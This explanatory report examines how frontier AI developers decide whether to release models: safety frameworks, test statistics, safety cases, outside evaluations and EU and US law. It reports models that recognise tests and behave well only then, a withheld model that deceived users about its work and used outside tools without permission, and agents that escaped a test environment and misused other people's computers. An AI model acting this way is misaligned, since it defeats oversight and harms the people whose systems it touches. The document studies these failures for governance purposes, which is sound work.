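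A manager who wants to launch on time may argue instead that one of the three successes shouldn't count because the refund was only £5. The refund may have done little damage, but the bank fixed the goals in advance to prevent this argument.

Developers of frontier models have to make the same decision, usually with much vaguer criteria.

### From a threshold to an outcome

Most of the frameworks that frontier developers have written for themselves start from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer has more to prove before releasing it, but the model has not failed a test.

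OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

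No test score corresponds exactly to OpenAI's description of its Critical capability level, so somebody has to decide how well protected a simulated target must be and how many successes are enough. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious rule because uncertainty counts against the model. OpenAI tightened its controls at once and paused Astra work that didn't meet them. If it had waited until it was sure, the work would have continued for another 25 days with weaker protection.

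The next step is to test whether the safeguards stop criminals from getting the dangerous ability out of the finished product, and stop the model from using it unprompted. The results then inform a judgement of the remaining risk. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The bank could check its 0.5 percent limit with arithmetic, but honest people could disagree about whether the same test results meet OpenAI's standard.

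OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

The release decision is usually a choice among several options. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a developer can use a model internally, offer access through its own servers or publish the weights. These options need different amounts of evidence. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall published weights, so evidence that would justify offering access through those servers may be far too weak to justify publishing the weights.

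A developer can also reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The small first release made the mistake easier to correct, but it also meant that OpenAI's own staff and systems were the first to encounter the failures.

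### How much a test should change the decision

A decision-maker has to combine a test result with what she already believed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is unsafe to release. Its test catches 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe, and the test would fail 80 of the unsafe models and 45 of the safe ones.

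| Result | Unsafe models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 80 | 45 | 80 out of 125, or 64 percent |
| Pass | 20 | 855 | 20 out of 875, or 2.3 percent |

If a model fails the test, the developer's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe rises from 10 to 64 percent. That is a good reason to hold the model back and investigate, although more than a third of the models that fail are safe. A pass lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent.

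Now suppose the model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, so that the test catches only 30 percent of unsafe models. Seventy unsafe models then pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the chance that a passing model is unsafe is 70 out of 925, or 7.6 percent, which is only slightly below the 10 percent estimated before the test. The developer sees the same test report in both cases, so it needs separate evidence about evaluation awareness to judge how much a pass reduces the chance that the model is unsafe.

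Whether 2.3 percent is low enough depends on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 20 times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the developer should release only when the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. So it should release at 2.3 percent and withhold at 7.6 percent. If the harm would be 100 times as great, the limit falls to about 1 percent, and even a pass on the better version of the test wouldn't justify release.

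A second test can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the original detection rate of 80 percent, a model that passed two equally accurate and independent tests would have a 0.5 percent chance of being unsafe. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, that chance stays at 2.3 percent.

The 10 percent starting estimate is the least certain number in the calculation. Someone who started at 30 percent would still be at 8.3 percent after the model passed the test, and someone who started at 2 percent would end at 0.4 percent. They could argue about the test when they actually disagree about the starting estimate. The detection rate is easier to study, because researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave and count how many the test catches. The measured rate may not apply to a model that learned to misbehave in some other way.

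The calculation also treats every model as either safe or unsafe. In practice, a model may be safe enough to answer questions but too risky to run a company's servers, which is why many release decisions allow only limited access.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

At OpenAI, a High finding means the company must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. A Critical finding means it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, mainly covers models it has already deployed externally.

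According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy matched each level of capability with a set of required protections, called AI Safety Levels. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. It relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and on Risk Reports, with provisions for their external review. An appendix covers commitments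 related to competitors.

A serious argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops and a less careful one carries on, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, and the careful company loses its influence over how others behave. But the condition weakens the pledge when competition makes it most tempting to cut corners, and Anthropic has a stake in how it judges its own lead. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle.

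The roadmap measures work rather than risk, so it doesn't replace the old pledge. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but the company could meet every goal of this sort and still have a model that it shouldn't release.

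Later that month, Anthropic strengthened the outside check. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick friendly ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that before general release, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because this requirement refers to general release, it is unclear how much evidence Google needs for a preview for selected customers. Google DeepMind (2025)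 also describes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, which is better than leaving readers to infer the decision from the model's release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a crossed threshold obliges | At High, sufficient safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Until February 2026, matching protections or a pause; since then, no unconditional pause | Added protections, and a safety case before general release |
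| Who decides | Leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The company, with escalation of high-risk cases to the board and the trust | A corporate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Check on the decision | Oversight by a board committee | External review of Risk Reports, by reviewers the trust approves | Mostly internal |

The details about escalation at Anthropic and the council at Google come from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison written before both companies revised their frameworks. Version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026) added a section on governance. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls that section thin and objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement, but welcomes other changes, including a new set of Tracked Capability Levels.

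Anthropic's trust has more power over outside review than it had a year ago, but none of the three companies lets an outsider veto a release. The advisers who know the evidence best are company employees, and the executives who make the decision are also responsible for revenue. The advisers' written recommendation helps only if the board, or someone else with authority, learns when executives overrule it.

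### Joining several tests into a safety case

The people who decide whether to release an AI system usually receive results from tests that measure different things. A red team may have found few jailbreaks, a replay may have predicted a low rate of dishonesty, and a test in a simulated company may have shown that an agent ignores its limits. Averaging these results would be meaningless. A safety case connects each result to the part of the argument that depends on it.

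Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but for now it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star".

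The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the practices that OpenAI recommends without combining them into a finished argument. A developer could arrange them into one like this.

| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI's guidelines call for | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misbehaviour | Agents and people check the training data; graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
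| A misbehaving model cannot reach outside systems | Red teams attack the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and every service the model could touch | The red teams used a less capable checkpoint than the one now in training |
| Staff would notice a harmful action and stop it in time | Live monitoring that catches a high share of harmful actions, alerts to a person on call, and automatic pauses | Nobody has measured how many actions the monitor misses |
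| Investigators could establish what happened | Records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards | Some activity never entered the records |

The argument's top-level claim is that continuing the run does not pose an unacceptable risk. If a test undermines one of the lower claims, the developer can see which part of the argument has lost its support. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a level at which this blocks further progress. That is sensible, because recognising tests more often would weaken the evidence from many other tests.

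Several layers of protection can support a much stronger conclusion than any one of them, provided they don't fail together. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model attempts something harmful during a run, that containment fails against 5 percent of attempts, and that monitoring misses 10 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance of a harmful action that escapes containment unnoticed is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 20,000. If the monitor misses every attempt that gets past containment, the chance is 1 in 2,000. The developer can't tell which figure is closer to the truth by testing each layer separately.

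The Hugging Face breach shows how a single error can affect more than one layer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. That monitoring should have caught the containment failure. A safety case for the test would have included an assumption about the model's abilities, and reviewers could have asked what supported it, though they might still have accepted a wrong answer.

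OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so even a complete safety case of this kind would not justify releasing the model. A case for release would need further claims about customers and attackers. Red teaming could support claims about attackers, replay could support claims about ordinary users, and scenario simulations could support claims about an agent with an opportunity to misbehave. The case would also have to specify the users, tools and conditions it covers.

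Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the safety case method carries over to advanced AI. Safety engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and the conditions in which people will use it, and they usually consider harm from intended use rather than from attackers. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems.

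The objection is a good reason not to treat an AI safety case as equal to one for an aircraft. OpenAI concedes something similar, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. But a developer that makes no safety case is still making assumptions about its model, and unwritten assumptions are harder to challenge. The greater danger is that people overlook a gap in the evidence because the argument is well written. A company could reduce that danger by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe and giving the decision-makers both documents.

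### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

The tests showed that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also found that Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long exchanges, and was more robust to prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The company checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, then ran new automated attacks. In the same release, it reported that its monitoring of Astra's reasoning was less dependable than it had been for Sol.

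Based on this evidence, OpenAI judged that it could release Astra if it restricted the most dangerous uses. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also monitors all external use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power.

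Much of OpenAI's published case compares Astra with Sol, but an improvement over the last model doesn't establish that the new one is safe enough. If new safeguards halve the number of successful attacks but each success can do ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as great. OpenAI needed to defend its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient for a Critical model. Readers could see the evidence of improvement more easily than how the company decided what counted as sufficient.

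Outsiders could check parts of the case. AISI and Apollo Research tested Astra, but AISI ran its supply-chain simulation without the cyber filters and Apollo had only three days, so neither result could establish whether the released product was safe. Customers began to get access two days after the Critical finding, which left outsiders almost no time to challenge the reasoning. OpenAI had been preparing since early August, so the short gap doesn't show that it rushed the safeguards.

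David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, later resigned. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy had to go deeper than particular rules or laws. He didn't say there that any finding about Astra was false, but his criticism matters to anyone who relies on such reports because he knew how the company produced them.

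### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The fullest account of the tests comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, in a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

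These findings concern what the model tends to do, not what it can do, so they didn't involve a new capability threshold. OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and judged that it had regressed too far. Altman described the decision not to release it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

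Holding back a nearly finished model is better evidence that tests can change a decision than any statement in a framework. But the decision was easier than it might look, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained on sale, so OpenAI could keep its customers while it worked on a replacement. The decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the failing model were the only one it had to compete with a rival's.

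Outsiders had much less to check than with GPT-6 Astra. The interview, as thezvi quotes it, gives no rates of deception, no number of trials and no limit that the model exceeded, so outsiders could not tell how bad the results were or whether the same results would have stopped GPT-6 Astra. The general finding is believable because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a flaw in its own product. An auditor would still want the figures, because they would show what the company treats as unacceptable and provide a standard to apply next time.

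Comparing a new model with the last one can also let standards slip. If each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, small declines can add up to a large one without any single release looking like a mistake. A fixed limit on deception, used alongside the comparison, would prevent this.

### Claude Opus 5.5: released

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, a few days before OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. By then Anthropic had revised its policy four more times since February, most recently in July, with version 3.4.

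Under the new policy, the reasoning about risk no longer depends only on whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires a fixed set of protections. For a Claude release, the model's system card gives the test results, Anthropic's Risk Reports give the company's judgement of overall risk, and an external review, where there is one, offers independent criticism. The dates of these documents matter because a Risk Report that Anthropic wrote before the model existed can't describe its test results, and a review that arrives after the launch can't have influenced the decision to release the model.

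Anthropic's policy lists external reviewers' timing and access as separate subjects, which is encouraging because reviewers need both. Reviewers can test the company's reasoning against evidence the public doesn't see, while readers of a redacted report can check only whether its published conclusions follow from its published evidence.

The release also shows how much the condition about competitors depends on judgement. A few days after it, thezvi argued that Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic a clear edge, and that the company could hold back any further model at that level until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic may not consider that edge a significant lead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said that it had decided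 this independently of any safety incident. The company's policy did not require the delay.

### Can developers move the line?

A developer that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, starting with the one that dropped the unconditional pause. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, eleven days after it found that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level. Even if a company acts in good faith, a limit gives little protection if the company can change it whenever a model comes close.

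Choosing which test results to publish after seeing them can mislead readers as much as moving the threshold, even if every published number is accurate. A developer might run five tests like the earlier one, each catching 80 percent of unsafe models and with independent errors, but publish only one that the model passed. An unsafe model has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one, and a safe model almost always will. A reader who thinks there was only one test would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 2.3 percent, when it is about 7 percent. The only protection is a list of planned tests, fixed in advance, with a result reported for each.

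Developers reply that fixed rules quickly become outdated, and they have good evidence. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from December 2023, and the company said it no longer fitted the systems it was building. Its tests had missed the failures of the long-running model in July, so if a rule had tied the company to those tests, it would have approved the model again. Some revisions also make a policy stricter, as Anthropic's did when it gave the trust power over reviewers. The monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing cost, according to Constantin, and a company that only wanted an easier test would be unlikely to choose that.

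But the reply justifies changing the rules only for future models, not for a model whose results the company has already seen. A developer could fix the thresholds and the list of tests before it evaluates a model, add tests whenever it discovers a new danger, and save any relaxation for the next model. If it had to relax a rule during an evaluation, it could publish the result under both the old rule and the new one, so that readers would know whether the change had decided the outcome. Anthropic already dates and lists its revisions, which makes such comparisons easier, although readers can't tell from a list of changes which releases depended on them.

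A company would find it harder to move thresholds that it shared with others. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set level. OpenAI argues that this would remove the competitive disadvantage of caution. It says it faced that disadvantage when it suspended training without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

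OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities. OpenAI has published its own models' progress, but the figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Before anyone uses perplexity as a limit, an independent body would need to measure it on the same text for every company.

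## What the law requires and whether developers act on findings

A developer can fix a flaw found in its own tests before anyone else hears of it, but when an outside tester publishes a flaw, anyone can look for the developer's response. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, looked for such responses with three colleagues and reported the results in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026).

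### How often developers respond in public

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They divided these into 1,120 distinct findings and kept only those that warranted a response. A finding had to report a bad result from actual tests, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers had also set criteria in advance for which risks were significant.

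| Stage | Findings | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19 percent |
| Met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85 percent |
| No specific and proportionate public response | 154 | 86 percent |

To be counted as responding to a finding, a company had to take a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the step publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, nor would an improvement announced without mentioning the outside testers. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14 percent) received a response that met this standard.

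The companies' own frameworks were a good yardstick, because a developer can't easily dismiss a hazard that its industry has publicly promised to manage. The standard for a response is also achievable. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor showed that an AI feature in the messaging service Slack could expose private information. Slack investigated the report, deployed a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

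#### Fixes that nobody announced

In the 86 percent figure, a company counts as not having responded even if it quietly repaired the flaw or announced the repair without saying who had prompted it, so the figure is not the share of hazards that developers ignored. Some companies have good reasons to stay silent. A detailed description of a repair can help attackers, and a company that had already found the flaw itself may see no reason to credit anyone else.

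If developers had fixed half of the 154 findings without announcing it, 77 of the 179 hazards (43 percent) would remain. If they had fixed nine in ten, about 15 (9 percent) would remain. The public record doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. It could also overstate repairs, because a company can announce a repair that doesn't work.

Timing and repetition also affect the result. Developers had less than three months to answer a finding from late August before the study came out. The 179 findings concern a small number of companies, and one company's silence about one kind of flaw may count several times, so the findings should not be treated as independent decisions.

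The researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to findings in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This is still a serious problem for auditors, because if outsiders can't tell whether a developer fixed last year's flaw, the auditor of this year's model has to test for it again.

#### Findings that nobody published

The study could count only published findings, and developers influence what outsiders publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over evaluators' publications over concerns about trade secrets. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, an exit clause in an evaluator's contract can make a developer more willing to take part, but it also lets the developer block the publication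 of adverse findings. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, with a guarantee that developers cannot block them. It cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as a precedent because four companies let METR publish without their approval, although the published version did not mark every removal of supporting context.

Unpublished findings could bias the Belfer figure of 14 percent in either direction. The true response rate is higher if companies repaired most of the flaws that stayed private, but lower if they used their control to hide flaws they didn't intend to repair.

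Outside testing is also a minority of what developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. The outside evaluations came from a few organisations that appear repeatedly across developers, some of them funded by the developers they help to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. A developer may therefore have acted on a finding and described the change in a document too vague for readers to connect the two.

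#### What governments did with the findings

Casper and his co-authors also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent), but only one of those cases involved binding action.

Regulators had few powers designed for frontier models during most of the period studied, so this result is weaker evidence about their willingness to act than it seems. The European Union's duties for such models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The European Commission could not enforce the EU duties until August 2026, the last month the study covered. Repeating the study in two years would be a much fairer test of whether governments act.

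### Products that passed their tests and then failed

Outside evaluators rarely examine ordinary business software, so most evidence about it comes from the companies that use it. Kota reports that in surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, roughly 42 to 52 percent of enterprises that evaluate AI before deployment had released an agent or language-model feature in the past 12 months that passed internal tests and later failed in use. The October 2026 figure was 42 percent, and about half of those failures reached customers.

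These numbers are weak evidence about businesses in general. Surveys by trade publications tend to reach people who follow the subject and choose to answer, and those people report on their own employers. A sample of 100 respondents would also have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, enough for chance to explain the whole range from 42 to 52 percent.

The question also counts companies rather than releases, so a company that released 50 features and had trouble with one counts the same as a company whose only release failed. A "failure" might be a badly formatted report or a leak of customer records. Companies that monitor their products carefully will notice more failures, so they may look worse than companies that don't check.

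In the October survey, 24 percent of respondents said they let AI agents change live systems without human review, and these respondents reported far more failures that testing had missed. The lack of review may have caused the extra failures, but companies that skip it may also release more often or give their agents harder work, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

The surveys support the conclusion that passing internal tests is a poor guarantee, though they can't establish how poor. Kota recommends that every test record name the person responsible for repairs and the changes that require a retest, a level of detail found in few laws.

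### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for ordinary and frontier systems. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes programs for assessing creditworthiness and AI components that keep regulated products safe. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must withstand errors and faults, and their developers must guard against attackers who tamper with training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes. Developers must also tell customers how accurate the system is.

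Article 15 sets no pass mark. Article 9 of the same law requires developers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Developers choose suitable metrics and thresholds themselves, with technical standards as a guide. They can also assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses. An outside body has to take part for some biometric systems and for products that already need independent certification.

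These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. National authorities will then be able to restrict a non-compliant system or take it off the market. The bank's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category even if the bank had EU customers, because the agent doesn't decide who gets credit.

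Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which they must document. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

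A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers who follow it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Evaluators often get little time and limited access and information, so a developer could follow the code's wording and still leave them unable to reach a firm conclusion.

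A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but after the release the Commission can evaluate it or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date from 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

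#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them. The law does not require any particular test or an outside audit.

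METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted that every policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds and committed the company to testing for them. SB 53 turns such voluntary commitments into legal duties by requiring a company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company still decides what the framework says. A developer with a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

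*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the approach of SB 53. Governments can entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what they say. But verification is the weaker part of the law, which doesn't entitle any state agency to test a model before release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is little to a company with billions in revenue.

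The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify as a loss-of-control incident. But another part of the definition covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Ziosi and colleagues say the state will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

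Two other California bills cover AI certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and certified developers would gain some legal protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that lost it could still sell its model. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

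#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but gives them only 72 hours to report. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

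The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, prohibiting developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have let the state challenge a release directly, but courts would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, using test results whose meaning experts still dispute.

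Illinois's SB 315 follows the model of SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in two states, Illinois and New York.

| Rule | Testing | Disclosure | Outside audit | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (from December 2027) | Required before release, against thresholds fixed in advance | Accuracy, to customers; technical records, to authorities | Only for some systems | Authorities can restrict or withdraw a system |
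| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required, including adversarial testing | Mainly to the AI Office | Not in the Act; expected in most cases under the code | No prior approval; the Commission can seek restriction or recall afterwards |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Public framework and release reports; incidents, to the state | No | None specific to releases |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | As the certifying body requires | To the certifying body | Voluntary | None |
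| California AB 1405 (2025 form) | No | Auditors enrol with the state | No, but regulates those who do audits | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Public framework; incidents, to the state | No | None specific to releases |

#### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. At a meeting with President Trump in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

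The accord is voluntary, so it sets no penalty for companies that break it and gives nobody the power to stop a release. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it brought in embedded assessors. A public pledge may also matter in court. If a company tells customers that outsiders check its safety practices and they don't, a state could argue that the company misled its customers. California has taken this approach to OpenAI's earlier promises.

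### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.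 The complaint makes these allegations "based on information and belief".

OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand misaligned behaviour and would continue to work with the attorney general. Anthropic's models and AISI's tests did cause similar incidents. Those incidents may bear on whether the suit is fair to OpenAI, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

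California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices challenged in the suit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring and secure test environments, and that the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled, but the court-ordered changes are still likely to matter more than the fines.

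A badly drafted order could harm testing. The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards while it experiments with its models, but testers have to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do. If an order required the safeguards of a released product to stay on at all times, OpenAI would find it harder to discover what its models can do before criminals do. An order requiring strong containment and live monitoring would reduce the danger and still allow these tests.

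No news outlet had reported a ruling by the end of November. OpenAI already faced lawsuits from at least eight states over other matters, including claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice.

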